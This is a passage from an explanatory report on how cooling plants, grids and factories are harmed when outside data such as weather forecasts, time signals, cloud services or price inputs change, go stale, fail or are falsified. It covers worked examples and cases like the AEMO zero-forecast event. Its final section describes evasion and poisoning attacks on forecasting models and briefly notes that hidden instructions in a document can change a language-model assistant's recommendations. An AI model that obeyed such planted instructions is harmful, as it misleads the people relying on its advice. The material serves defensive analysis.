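The model can estimate the effect of temperature, 150 kW per degree, from years of records, and it needs the new period only to estimate the indicator's weight of 300. Without the indicator, the engineers would have to either mix two incompatible sets of records or discard the older one. But the indicator doesn't help on the first day, because the records don't yet contain any cases with v = 1 from which to estimate its weight.

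The German tests don't measure that first day either, because the networks had already learned from more than a year of forecasts from the latest version when each test began. The tests therefore compare ways to retrain after an upgrade and don't measure how badly an unadjusted model does. Primo and colleagues also did not report a long-record network without indicators, so it is hard to say how much the indicators contributed. For the simplest statistical method they tried, preliminary tests favoured using only the data since the latest upgrade. A long record with a version indicator is therefore a sensible default for a flexible model with plenty of data, but not for every model.

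Another way to cope is to run the new weather model on past dates, so that users have a long record from a single version. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020) describe this as ideal in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, but it takes so much computing that it competes for resources with improving the model itself, and a plant has to rely on the provider to do it. Retraining continually on a sliding window of recent data takes less computing, but Vannitsem and colleagues warn that accuracy often drops for a time after an upgrade while the window fills with new cases.

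To calculate that temporary drop for the cooling plant, suppose the scheduler keeps its slope of 150 and resets its constant every day to fit the last 30 days. After k days of corrected forecasts, the constant has risen from 1,700 to 1,700 + 10k, and the prediction is still (300 − 10k) kW too low. The error falls to 200 kW, the size of the reserve, only when k reaches 10, so the plant is short for the first ten days. A five-day window would cut this to two days, but it would make the model's forecasts fluctuate more in normal times and leave it with hardly any data from hot weather.

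Another common technique finds past forecasts that resemble today's and uses what happened on those days. *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (Hu, Cervone and colleagues, 2021) points out that this technique assumes the weather model stays the same, so upgrades meant to improve the forecast may break that assumption. Which correction method works best can also change. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tracked several methods for wind gusts over time. Some dropped out of the leading group and later returned, because the weather model had changed or because the methods adapted differently. A plant that chose its method in a single trial before installation might have chosen differently a few years later.

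### The move to AI weather models

Replacing a physics-based weather model with an AI model is probably a bigger change than most upgrades, because physics-based models solve equations for the atmosphere, while AI models learn patterns from past weather. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), ECMWF has run an AI ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show the uncertainty, as an operational service since July 2025. It runs alongside ECMWF's physics-based system, produces forecasts ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Those savings give forecast vendors a strong reason to switch.

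The same study compared both kinds of forecast before and after statistical correction. Correction improved both and made the gap between them much smaller. The significant differences that remained were mostly at short lead times, where the physics-based forecasts were better. This is fairly good news for a customer who refits its model after a switch, although a plant that schedules chillers a few hours ahead depends on those short lead times. The comparison provides little evidence about a customer who doesn't refit and so applies a correction learned from one kind of forecast to the other.

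Such a customer could be worse off than the accuracy of either source suggests. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, cites a study of low-level winds in which an ECMWF physics-based forecast and the AI model Pangu-Weather had opposite biases. Opposite biases can offset each other when the two forecasts are combined, but replacing one forecast with the other shifts the predictions by the sum of the two errors. If the same were true of temperature, a forecast that ran 1 °C too cold might replace one that ran 1 °C too warm. The two would be equally accurate, but the forecast temperature would drop by 2 °C, and the cooling plant would again be 300 kW too low.

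It is still partly unclear how well a correction made for one forecast source works with another. *Universal Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) tested a single method for adding local detail on three AI models and two physics-based ones. The method consistently improved short- and medium-range forecasts from all five, which suggests that some corrections carry over. But the gain depended on the model, and for temperature near the ground it was largest for the AI models. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) found that the physics-based model was better at predicting dry conditions in Africa. Switching models can therefore improve forecasts for one variable or type of weather and worsen them for another.

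Services often blend several models into one forecast. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) examines adding AI ensembles to such a blend for temperature, and notes that few studies have applied statistical correction to AI models. The mix of models behind a temperature forecast can change while the customer still receives it with the same name, unit and format.

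A utility can also adapt the weather model itself, instead of the usual approach of learning a correction for a fixed upstream model. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) describes training a general AI weather model further on measurements from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, so that one set of weights serves hundreds of sites. A utility that controlled its own copy of the weights could decide when the weather model changed, although it would still need outside observations to start each forecast.

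### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

The best-measured example of a change in the world is the shift in electricity demand when governments told people to stay at home in 2020. Demand forecasts use the calendar, the weather and recent consumption. These inputs were still correct, but a mild Tuesday in March no longer led to the same demand as in earlier years.

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested the type of model that their employer, the French electricity company EDF, mainly relies on. They trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019. They used measured temperatures instead of forecasts, so the errors don't include any mistakes by the weather service. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand for the fixed model and some alternatives.

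| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Updated after each observation | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Updated, with 16 March marked as a break | not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Adjusted using Italian data | not applicable | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
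| Weighted mix of 12 models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The fixed model's error more than tripled in the first month. Updating the model helped, and helped considerably more when the researchers marked the date of the break, which let the model change a lot at that point. This works much like a version indicator, in that a person records that something has changed and the model estimates the size of the change from the data.

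Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues also applied the change in Italian demand to the French model. In the first two days, this gave a typical error of 1,984 MW, against 3,005 MW for the fixed model. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the adjustment was roughly doubling the forecast error compared with no adjustment. The Saturday rule performed poorly by itself but improved the combined forecast, because it predicted too little demand while the other models predicted too much.

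Grid operators' own forecasts were also inaccurate, even after a month of manual adjustments. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) reports that California's forecasts were 1.28% too high in April 2019 and 5.39% too high in April 2020. Germany's went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high. The German error got smaller but changed sign. Anyone who had learned to add 3.5% to the German forecast would have ended up about 6% too high, which is the corrected-bias problem again with a different cause.

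Other studies found effects of a similar size. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) compared several forecasting models before and during lockdown and found that some errors almost tripled. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimated that lockdowns reduced demand by 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany. Its model still had difficulty with the abrupt change in demand, even when given the lockdown dates in hindsight.

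Chen and colleagues improved their forecasts with data from Apple and Google on how much people were travelling. This was a reasonable response to a changed world, but it made the forecasts depend on two outside suppliers.

These errors were expensive, and Obst and colleagues call them a threat to the proper functioning of the network, but none of the studies attributes a blackout to them. One reason may be that every fixed or adaptive model predicted too much demand at the start of the French lockdown, and too much generation is usually easier to deal with than too little. A model that had fully adapted to lockdown would have predicted too little demand if everyone had gone back to work at once.

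Less dramatic changes of this kind are part of normal operation. In *UniWind*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 24 wind-farm datasets and point out that the same wind can produce very different amounts of power, because turbines may run normally, stand idle, or have their output capped below what the wind would allow. In *Transfer Learning in the Field of Renewable Energies*, Schreiber (2019) gives the example of a new rule that switches turbines off at night. When the rule takes effect, there is no record of how the farm behaves under it, and the forecaster may have to go back to a physical formula based on rotor area, wind speed and air density.

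### Why the outcome often comes too late

In principle, plant operators can detect all these changes by comparing predictions with outcomes. How useful this is depends on how soon the outcome is known and what the operators have already done by then. The National Academies committee notes that when a system predicts the paths of cars and pedestrians, the true paths can be observed within a few seconds, so engineers can recalibrate the system while it runs. A day-ahead forecast for a wind farm, as Xu and colleagues define it, has to be final before the delivery day begins, so operators can see any error only after they have committed to a schedule.

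The cooling plant has the same problem on a shorter timescale. It must start a large chiller well before two o'clock, but the load that would prove the prediction wrong doesn't occur until then. If the provider corrects its forecast overnight, the load data will show no sign of a problem until the first shortage. Comparing the new forecasts with the old ones, or with the roof thermometer, could give an earlier warning because neither comparison needs the afternoon's load.

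One bad day may not convince staff that something has changed, either, because they will have seen odd days before. A model that reacts to every odd day will also be unreliable in normal times. In the first two days of the French lockdown, the updated model with a marked break had a typical error of 2,674 MW, only 11% less than the fixed model's, because it needed data from the new conditions before it could adapt to them. Over the month, it did much better.

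Sometimes the records don't include the true outcome. Xu and colleagues explain that nobody directly measures the power a wind farm could have produced while its operators were limiting its output. Low output might be due to weak wind, an operating limit or both. The researchers estimated the available power from past behaviour and used rules to label likely shutdowns and limits, but they had no operating logs to check the labels against.

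A shortage hides part of the cooling load in a similar way. On the 30 °C day after the provider's correction, the model predicts 6,200 kW, the plant runs 6,400 kW of chillers and the true load is 6,500 kW. A meter on the chilled water records only the heat that the chillers removed, which is at most 6,400 kW, so the error appears to be 200 kW instead of 300 kW. The measured error can never exceed the reserve, so days with a severe shortage look no worse than days when the reserve was just enough.

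Changes that affect only rare conditions take the longest to cause problems. If a provider's forecasts were 2 °C too warm only on days above 28 °C, and the provider corrects this in November, the plant's predictions will match its loads all winter and spring. The first shortage may come in July, eight months after the correction that caused it.

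## When outside data arrive late, go stale or stop

In the cases so far, the plant received a new value whenever it expected one. Feeds can also deliver values late or not at all. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of faults in computer-controlled physical systems, distinguishes these timing faults from false values. Plant software often turns a timing fault into a false value by replacing a value that never arrived with a number that looks normal.

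### What the model receives when a feed fails

Staleness is the age of a data value at the moment the system uses it. A value becomes stale when its transmission is delayed or when its source stops updating while the connection still works. The table shows how these and other failures would reach the cooling plant's model.

| Failure | What happens | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The one o'clock temperature arrives at 1:20 | A correct but old value, which looks new if the software records only its arrival time |
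| Staleness without delay | The provider's file stops updating, but the plant still downloads it every five minutes | The same number each time, with a recent download time |
| Partial loss | Some weather stations drop out of a regional average | An average of the remaining stations, in the usual format |
| Total loss | The connection fails | An error, a missing value, or whatever the software puts in the gap |
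| Permanent withdrawal | The provider closes the service | The same as total loss at first, and later another provider's values |

Partial loss of a feed is easy to overlook because the file can still contain a believable value. Suppose the feed gives the average temperature of ten stations, seven at 28 °C and three in a hotter district at 34 °C. The average is 29.8 °C. If the three hotter stations lose their connection, the average falls to 28 °C and the predicted load drops by 270 kW, which is more than the plant's reserve.

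Delay can also arise inside the plant. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, describe an inspection model that processes images more slowly than the production line moves, so defective products can pass uninspected. If the line carries ten items a second and the model needs an eighth of a second for each, two items in every ten go unchecked, but the model's measured accuracy on the other eight does not change.

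### Why an error message is safer than a believable number

Suppose the scheduler replaces the morning's forecast with the provider's latest temperature as the day goes on. The feed stops at eleven, when it is 24 °C outdoors. By two o'clock it is 30 °C and the true load is 6,500 kW. The result depends on how the software handles the missing readings.

| Response to the gap | Temperature used | Cooling scheduled, with reserve (kW) | Shortage at two o'clock (kW) |
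|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 24 °C | 5,800 | 700 |
| Fill in the yearly average | 12 °C | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Fill in zero | 0 °C | 2,200 | 4,300 |
| Report an error, after which staff start every chiller | None | All available | None |

Repeating the last value causes the smallest shortage of the three substitutes, but it is probably the most dangerous in practice. Few people would question 24 °C on a summer day, whereas zero would look absurd and a simple limit would reject it. The repeated value is also correct at first, so there is hardly any error to find at five past eleven. The error then grows gradually while every reading looks normal.

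Stopping with an error uses some extra electricity and may reduce production, but staff learn of the problem while they can still act. It is safer only if a person or an automatic system responds. If the scheduler stops with an error at eleven and the chillers stay as they were, the plant will still be 700 kW short at two.

*Stale Data Detection*, a guide to readings that control sites exchange, defines stale data as values that have a "good" quality label but don't fluctuate as expected. It excludes zeros because a zero reading normally doesn't fluctuate. This is reasonable for many signals, but a false zero can be just as harmful as a frozen reading.

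### Zero forecasts on the Australian grid

A forecasting company caused this kind of failure on Australia's main electricity grid on 19 August 2025. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) tells large power stations how much to generate, and it needs forecasts of how much wind and solar farms could produce. Some farms supply their own forecasts through a specialist provider. One provider updated its software, and from 11:45 to 12:15 it wrongly forecast that 34 plants could produce nothing, according to an AEMO declaration reproduced in WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (2025).

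A wind or solar farm can have zero output. AEMO's system accepted the forecasts and set the plants' targets to 0 MW. Many of the plants kept generating at nearly their previous level, while other power stations presumably had instructions to make up the difference. The surplus was about 1,550 MW.

When supply exceeds demand, the frequency of the alternating current rises. WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025) quotes AEMO's timeline, in which the frequency left its normal band at 11:52 and peaked at 50.21 Hz at 12:06. The band's upper limit is 50.15 Hz. The frequency settled back inside the band after 1,139 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

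AEMO increased the reserves that push frequency down, and the provider found the fault and withheld all its forecasts. Because the forecasts were now missing, AEMO's system switched automatically to AEMO's own wind and solar forecasts, a fallback that a forecast of zero had not triggered.

AEMO's account mentions no blackout or damaged equipment. The event still mattered for safety as well as commercially, because a grid whose frequency is already high has less room for another disturbance, such as the sudden disconnection of a large factory. AEMO noted that no standard specifies how the frequency should behave in such an event, and proposed that the responsible panel consider one. The same thing could happen whether the provider's forecasts came from a learned model or from written rules.

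### How old a value can safely be

A plant can calculate how long it can keep using an old value. If the outdoor temperature can rise by 3 °C an hour, the cooling load can rise by 450 kW an hour, and the 200 kW reserve covers

200 ÷ (150 × 3) = 0.44 hours,

or about 27 minutes. In general,

maximum age = reserve ÷ (sensitivity × rate of change),

where sensitivity is how much the required output changes for each unit of the input. The rate should be the fastest rise that the plant has to withstand, not the average. A fall in temperature only makes the plant run more chillers than it needs.

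The 27 minutes must cover the whole time from the measurement until the equipment delivers its cooling. If a small chiller takes ten minutes to reach full output, the temperature can be at most about 17 minutes old when the start command goes out. Other errors use up the same reserve, so if the provider's rounding has already used up 60 kW, the remaining 140 kW covers less than 19 minutes.

The formula can also give the reserve needed for data of a given age. Even when nothing is wrong, a feed that updates once an hour delivers values that are up to an hour old. The plant would need a reserve of 450 kW to use this feed safely at this rate of warming. The plant can therefore pay for fresher data or for running more chillers.

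A forecast ages differently, because one made at 6:00 a.m. for 2:00 p.m. may still be right at 2:00. The relevant rate is how quickly newer forecasts for the same hour could diverge from it. If they could diverge by 0.5 °C per hour, the limit is 200 ÷ (150 × 0.5), or about 2 hours and 40 minutes, so the scheduler should not rely on the 6:00 forecast after 8:40 a.m. This limit allows for new information since 6:00 but leaves no margin for the error in the newest forecast.

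### Time signals

Software calculates a value's age by subtracting its timestamp from the current time, so the source's clock and the plant's clock both have to be right. If the plant's clock is ten minutes slow, a temperature that is 35 minutes old appears to be 25 minutes old and falls within the 27-minute limit. Bulusu notes that inconsistent clocks can also lead different parts of a system to make incompatible decisions.

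NIST distributes official US time over the internet. Its campus in Boulder, Colorado, lost mains power at about 22:23 UTC on 17 December 2025 during high winds, and a standby generator then failed, Tom's Hardware reports. Another generator kept the time servers running, but they no longer had an accurate time reference. Two days later, NIST's Jeff Sherman wrote that he planned to disable the servers to avoid sending out the wrong time, according to a message reproduced in the forum post *NTP at NIST Boulder has lost power*. A computer that consults several time servers can do without one, but a wrong time might mislead it.

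Sherman (2025), in *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site*, put the error at no more than 5 microseconds, far below the uncertainty of about a millisecond for time sent over the public internet, and concluded that users had not been affected. The error therefore caused neither danger nor lost production.

A separate clock failure at NIST's Gaithersburg campus shifted its servers by about 10 milliseconds, according to a notice in FeedBagel's *NIST Gaithersburg Atomic Clock Failure Causes -10ms Time Step*. The cooling load changes by at most about one watt in that time. But 10 milliseconds is more than half a cycle of the 60 Hz current on American grids, so the same error would make a comparison of the current at two ends of a power line useless. This is why equipment that makes such comparisons normally gets its time from satellites.

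### Position signals in a solar storm

The solar storm of May 2024 made satellite positions unreliable. Many tractors steer using real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning, in which a base station at a known location measures the error in the satellite signals and sends corrections to nearby machines. Precision Farming Dealer reprints the text messages that LandMark Implement, a John Deere dealer with 20 stores in Nebraska and Kansas, sent its customers.

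At 5 pm on Friday 10 May, the dealer reported problems across its whole area. At 6:30 it advised farmers to turn off RTK and use other correction signals, SF2 and SF3. By nine the next morning, it believed these were badly degraded too, although they still let machines run. The storm had distorted the corrections from the base stations, so RTK, the more precise system, had produced the larger errors. Tractors shifted sharply in the field and some changed heading.

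On one pass, the gap between neighbouring strips of planting was 10 inches wide, yet the receiver gave a quality figure of 1.1, which normally means good accuracy. This figure describes how well the satellites are spread across the sky, so it can stay good while the atmosphere distorts their signals, much as a stale reading can keep its "good" label.

Most of the documented harm was lost production. A Nebraska farmer told 404 Media that tractors sat shut down at the ends of fields in the middle of corn planting. *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers* also describes tractors that lurched back and forth until farmers switched to manual control or stopped. That movement could have injured someone nearby, but neither account reports an injury.

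Reliance on the GPS signal had also made it harder to work without it. farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* explains that satellite guidance let manufacturers build much wider planters without the physical markers that drivers once followed. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may forget the manual skills they need during an outage.

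The dealer expected that, for months after the storm, rows planted during it would not line up with the tractors' stored guidance lines. A later job such as spraying could therefore go wrong even with a perfect satellite signal.

### Cloud outages and services that close

If a plant gets its set-points from a vendor's cloud, an outage cuts off new set-points as well as data. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025) reports that a 15-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, disrupted at least hundreds of companies on 20 October 2025. That outage lasted more than 30 times as long as the cooling plant's 27-minute limit. Nine days later, a configuration error disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud for eight hours. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* names Alaska Airlines and Heathrow's website among the services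 affected.

On 7 February 2026, a transformer failure at an Azure site in the western United States began an incident that lasted nearly 44 hours. *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026) lists IoT Hub, which connects industrial and other devices to the cloud, and Azure Monitor, which customers use to watch their systems, among the affected services. A plant that relied on both could have lost its readings and the alarm that would have reported the loss. Private connections can be disrupted too. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records degraded connectivity on 30 September in ExpressRoute, its private link between customers' sites and the cloud.

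The evidence that these outages stopped industrial equipment is weaker. *The Vulnerabilities of Connection*, from Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, reports that major carmakers run production systems on AWS, and Smart Industry describes frozen dashboards and stalled processes in general terms. Detailed public accounts of stoppages at named factories are hard to find, but companies have little reason to publish them, so the lack of accounts doesn't show that stoppages were rare. The documented harm is mainly lost business. Danger to people at a plant is a plausible risk, but there is no well-documented case of it from these outages.

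Providers sometimes shut down a service permanently, and waiting won't restore it. Apple bought the weather service Dark Sky in 2020 and closed its data feed to outside developers in March 2023. Google shut down IoT Core, a service for connecting equipment to its cloud, in August 2023 after giving a year's notice. These closures aren't evidence that any plant suffered harm.

The greater risk may come when a plant switches to a replacement provider, because the model has learned to allow for the old provider's errors. Even a more accurate provider can then cause a shortage, just as a corrected forecast can. Engineers can compare the two feeds during the notice period, but if the old provider announces in October that it will close in January, the comparison will include no hot days. The old feed will be gone by summer, when differences between the two matter most.

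### Feeds that fail together

A second feed is an obvious precaution. It helps less if both feeds can fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure.

Suppose a plant uses two weather feeds, each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose a tenth of each feed's downtime comes from outages in a cloud region that both providers use. Those outages alone leave the plant without weather data 0.1% of the time. Including the times when unrelated failures overlap, the total is about nine and a half hours a year, more than ten times as long as before, even though each feed is just as reliable.

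Customers can't easily see which services their suppliers have in common. The AWS outage began with a fault in the system that directs traffic to DynamoDB, an AWS database. Many other AWS services use DynamoDB internally, and IncidentHub's *Major Cloud Outages of 2025* counts 141 affected services. Two vendors with different products and contracts could both have depended on DynamoDB.

A backup site can fail at the same time as the primary one. On 22 April 2023, at about 15:46, several pieces of network equipment failed at both the primary and secondary data centres of AusNet, a network company in the Australian state of Victoria. AEMO (2024) reports that this cut off all supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) for the state's electricity transmission equipment. SCADA collects readings from distant equipment and sends commands to it. AEMO suspended the state's electricity spot market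 on 22 and 23 April.

A total loss of data doesn't always cause a loss of power. AEMO's *Preliminary Report* (2021) describes a failure of its own SCADA service on 24 January 2021, which lasted 70 minutes. The AEMO final report lists no impact on generation or customers' supply. But WattClarity found that during the outage a limit in the dispatch calculation rapidly reduced the output of many Queensland generators, and the price there reached $15,000 per megawatt-hour. The known harm was financial. Such failures aren't rare. WattClarity counted 18 losses of SCADA data on the Australian grid from 2021 to 2023, ten of them in 2023.

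Weather feeds can share an error as well as an outage. Two providers may sell forecasts that both come from ECMWF's model. If that model predicts 25 °C for a 30 °C afternoon, both feeds will contain 25 and the plant will be 550 kW short after using its reserve. Comparing the feeds would make matters worse, because their agreement would seem to confirm the wrong forecast. A roof thermometer can't replace a forecast, but its readings don't depend on ECMWF's model.

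The 34 Australian plants all used the same forecast provider and received the same faulty update. A fault in only one plant's forecast would hardly have affected the grid. An operator that chose this provider could have judged the risk to its own plant correctly and still contributed to a much larger risk to the grid.

### A queue for remote help in San Francisco

An event that affects many users at once can also overload a service that is still working. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, including traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests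 created a backlog and delayed some responses.

To see how such a backlog grows, suppose 20 workers each need a minute to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute, so they easily keep up when 10 arrive. If a blackout raises the number arriving to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker, even though every worker is answering as fast as before.

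The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services during this outage. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, whereas Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, some of which may involve the same car.

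Several accounts suggest that the queue was the main bottleneck. A Waymo manager told city supervisors that the cars coped early in the blackout but that requests overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that the company couldn't help so many cars at once. Emergency dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline 31 times, also had to wait, in one case for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

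But the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out. From the street, a car that couldn't connect would have looked the same as one waiting its turn. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote workers it has per car or how long the cars blocked traffic, so outsiders can't work out how much each cause contributed.

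Industrial vendors could face the same kind of surge. If one cloud outage stops the schedulers at 200 plants, the vendor's engineers will receive 200 calls in the same hour, and a plant that usually gets an answer in five minutes may wait much longer than its reserve lasts. Automated requests can cause a similar backlog. Singal reports that during one Azure outage, which lasted more than ten hours, Microsoft added capacity several times but could not keep up with the backlog and repeated requests, and eventually had to take traffic off the service to repair it.

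Waymo has since changed its system so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, and cars then don't need to request help at each dark traffic signal. This should shorten the queue of requests considerably, provided the alert reaches the cars before the mobile network fails.

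## When someone falsifies the outside data

The failures described so far were accidents. The error from a frozen reading or an unannounced correction is unrelated to how much reserve a plant keeps, so it is often too small to matter or in a harmless direction. A person who falsifies data can choose the size, direction and timing of the error.

### Influence without access to the plant

An outsider who wanted to stop one of the cooling plant's chillers would normally have to get through several firewalls to reach its controller. But the operator allows the weather forecast through those firewalls every day, and a low enough forecast temperature keeps a chiller off just as a command from the control room would.

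Someone could falsify a temperature reading at the instrument, in the provider's computers, or on its way to the plant, and the plant's operator controls none of these places. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting Attacks* (2025), which examines how false demand forecasts could disrupt power restoration after an outage, explains that most such research concentrates on weather because a power company's own measurements stay on internal systems, whereas weather data often come from third parties over outside connections. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) points out that a company can keep its forecasting model safe but still has to feed it external weather data. Outside data can also be text, and instructions hidden in a document can change what a language-model assistant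 recommends after reading it.

A deliberate error can do far more harm than an accidental one of similar size. Suppose ordinary forecast errors cause errors in the cooling plant's predicted load that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 kW. The 200 kW reserve is then too small on about 2.3% of afternoons. If someone lowers every temperature forecast by 1.4 °C, which few people would notice, the predicted load falls by 210 kW and the reserve is too small on about 54% of afternoons.

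### False live values and poisoned training data

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of falsification by when they happen. An evasion attack alters the live input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the data used to train it.

In the cooling plant, a false live forecast of 28 °C for a 30 °C afternoon makes the model predict 6,200 kW instead of 6,500 kW. The plant is still 100 kW short after using its reserve. The error lasts until the next unfalsified forecast arrives.

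Now suppose that the live forecasts are honest but somebody has added 2 °C to every temperature in the weather archive. The engineers fit their model to the archive and get

load = 1,700 + 150x,

which is the formula that an honest provider's 2 °C fault produced earlier. With correct live forecasts, it predicts 300 kW too little every day. Retraining on the same archive gives the same formula again. Engineers usually test a new model on records that they kept out of training, but here those records contain the same extra 2 °C, so the model passes the test perfectly.

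Comparing predictions with actual loads would reveal this error within days, but not until summer if the false entries concerned only hot weather. Poisoning can therefore last longer and be harder to trace than a false live value, but the attacker has to act before training and has less control over when the harm occurs. The experiments below all used false live input, so they don't show how well poisoning would work.

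### False temperatures and the Swiss power supply

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) is an early demonstration from the University of Washington. The researchers trained three neural networks to predict Swiss electricity demand a day ahead, using hourly demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and past temperature forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. The forecasts came from Dark Sky, a weather service that Apple later closed.

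They then changed the temperatures by at most 4 °F (2.2 °C) and measured how much the predictions changed. They assumed the attacker didn't know the internal values of the company's model. In one version, the attacker had the same historical records and trained a stand-in model on them. In the other, the attacker could submit inputs to the real model and see its predictions. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

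| Forecasting model | Honest temperatures | False temperatures, using a stand-in model | False temperatures, using answers from the real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The three models were about equally accurate with unaltered data, and their accuracy didn't indicate how badly they would do with false data. At some hours, changing the temperature by just 1 °F changed the recurrent network's prediction by more than 500 MW, when normal demand was between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. Real demand is probably much less sensitive to temperature. The attack worked by finding temperature patterns to which the model overreacted, so an engineer who knew only how demand depends on weather would have underestimated the risk. The cooling plant uses a simple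 formula that can't overreact in this way, but a neural network that replaced it might.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a grid operator using these predictions. The operator scheduled generators a day ahead to meet the predicted demand plus a 3% reserve, then had to meet the real demand with the generators that were running. When false temperatures lowered the predictions, the simulated operator had to cut supply to some customers on 19 of 70 days (27%) with the stand-in model and on 22 days (31%) with answers from the real one. On at least 60 of the 70 days, the running generators couldn't increase or reduce their output fast enough to follow demand.

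The generators had a total capacity of 11,900 MW, well above the highest normal demand, so the shortages happened because too few of them were running. In one example, the operator left a 1,500 MW generator off because of the false forecast, and midday demand exceeded the prediction by more than 1,000 MW. A 3% reserve on a forecast of 8,000 MW is only 240 MW, too little to cover that gap. When false temperatures raised the predictions, the operator ran generators it didn't need. This cost money, on some days four to five times the normal cost of an hour's operation, but nobody lost power.

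These percentages don't estimate the risk to the real Swiss grid. The simulation had seven generators and no limits on what power lines could carry. It treated the country as a single customer with no imports, and it didn't allow another generator to start during the day when demand was higher than expected. Chen and colleagues expected more constraints, such as line limits, to make the attacks more harmful. They also didn't report how many bad days occurred with unaltered forecasts, so the simulated grid itself may have caused some of the failures to follow demand.

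Real grids also usually have a larger margin. Operators normally plan for the sudden loss of any one large component, a rule known as N-1. In the simulation, covering the loss of a 1,500 MW generator would have required 1,500 MW of reserve, enough to absorb a 1,000 MW error without cutting supply. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause Physical Consequences* (2020) argues that this rule is a strong protection, although the paper deals with false readings from the grid's own instruments, not weather data. Even so, the error would have used two-thirds of the reserve, leaving too little to cover the loss of that generator on the same afternoon.

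### False prices and factory schedules

Kortmann and Cramer asked a similar question about factories that save money by using more electricity when it is cheap. They trained a neural network to forecast the next day's German electricity prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power. They falsified these inputs and used the resulting price forecasts to schedule several simulated factories through November 2024. They then calculated what each schedule would have cost at the real prices.

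The researchers looked at plots of the altered inputs to judge which changes a person would probably miss, and set the limit at about a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows monthly results for four factories that use electricity to drive chemical reactions. In the table, small changes are at this limit and large changes are five times as big.

| Product | Saving with honest data | Saving lost after small changes | Saving lost after large changes |
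|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and caustic soda | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Every factory kept more than 90% of its saving when the changes to the data were small enough to escape notice. Large changes removed most of the saving, and the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run at a steady rate.

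The false inputs in the table were designed to turn the daily price pattern upside down, so that expensive hours looked cheap. Kortmann and Cramer also tried inputs designed only to make the price forecast as wrong as possible. These caused two to three times as much forecast error but cost the factories much less.

For example, say a factory has to use 2 MWh of electricity over two hours and can run at anything from 0.5 to 1.5 MW. The true price is €50 per MWh in the first hour and €90 in the second.

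| Forecast prices | Schedule | Actual cost |
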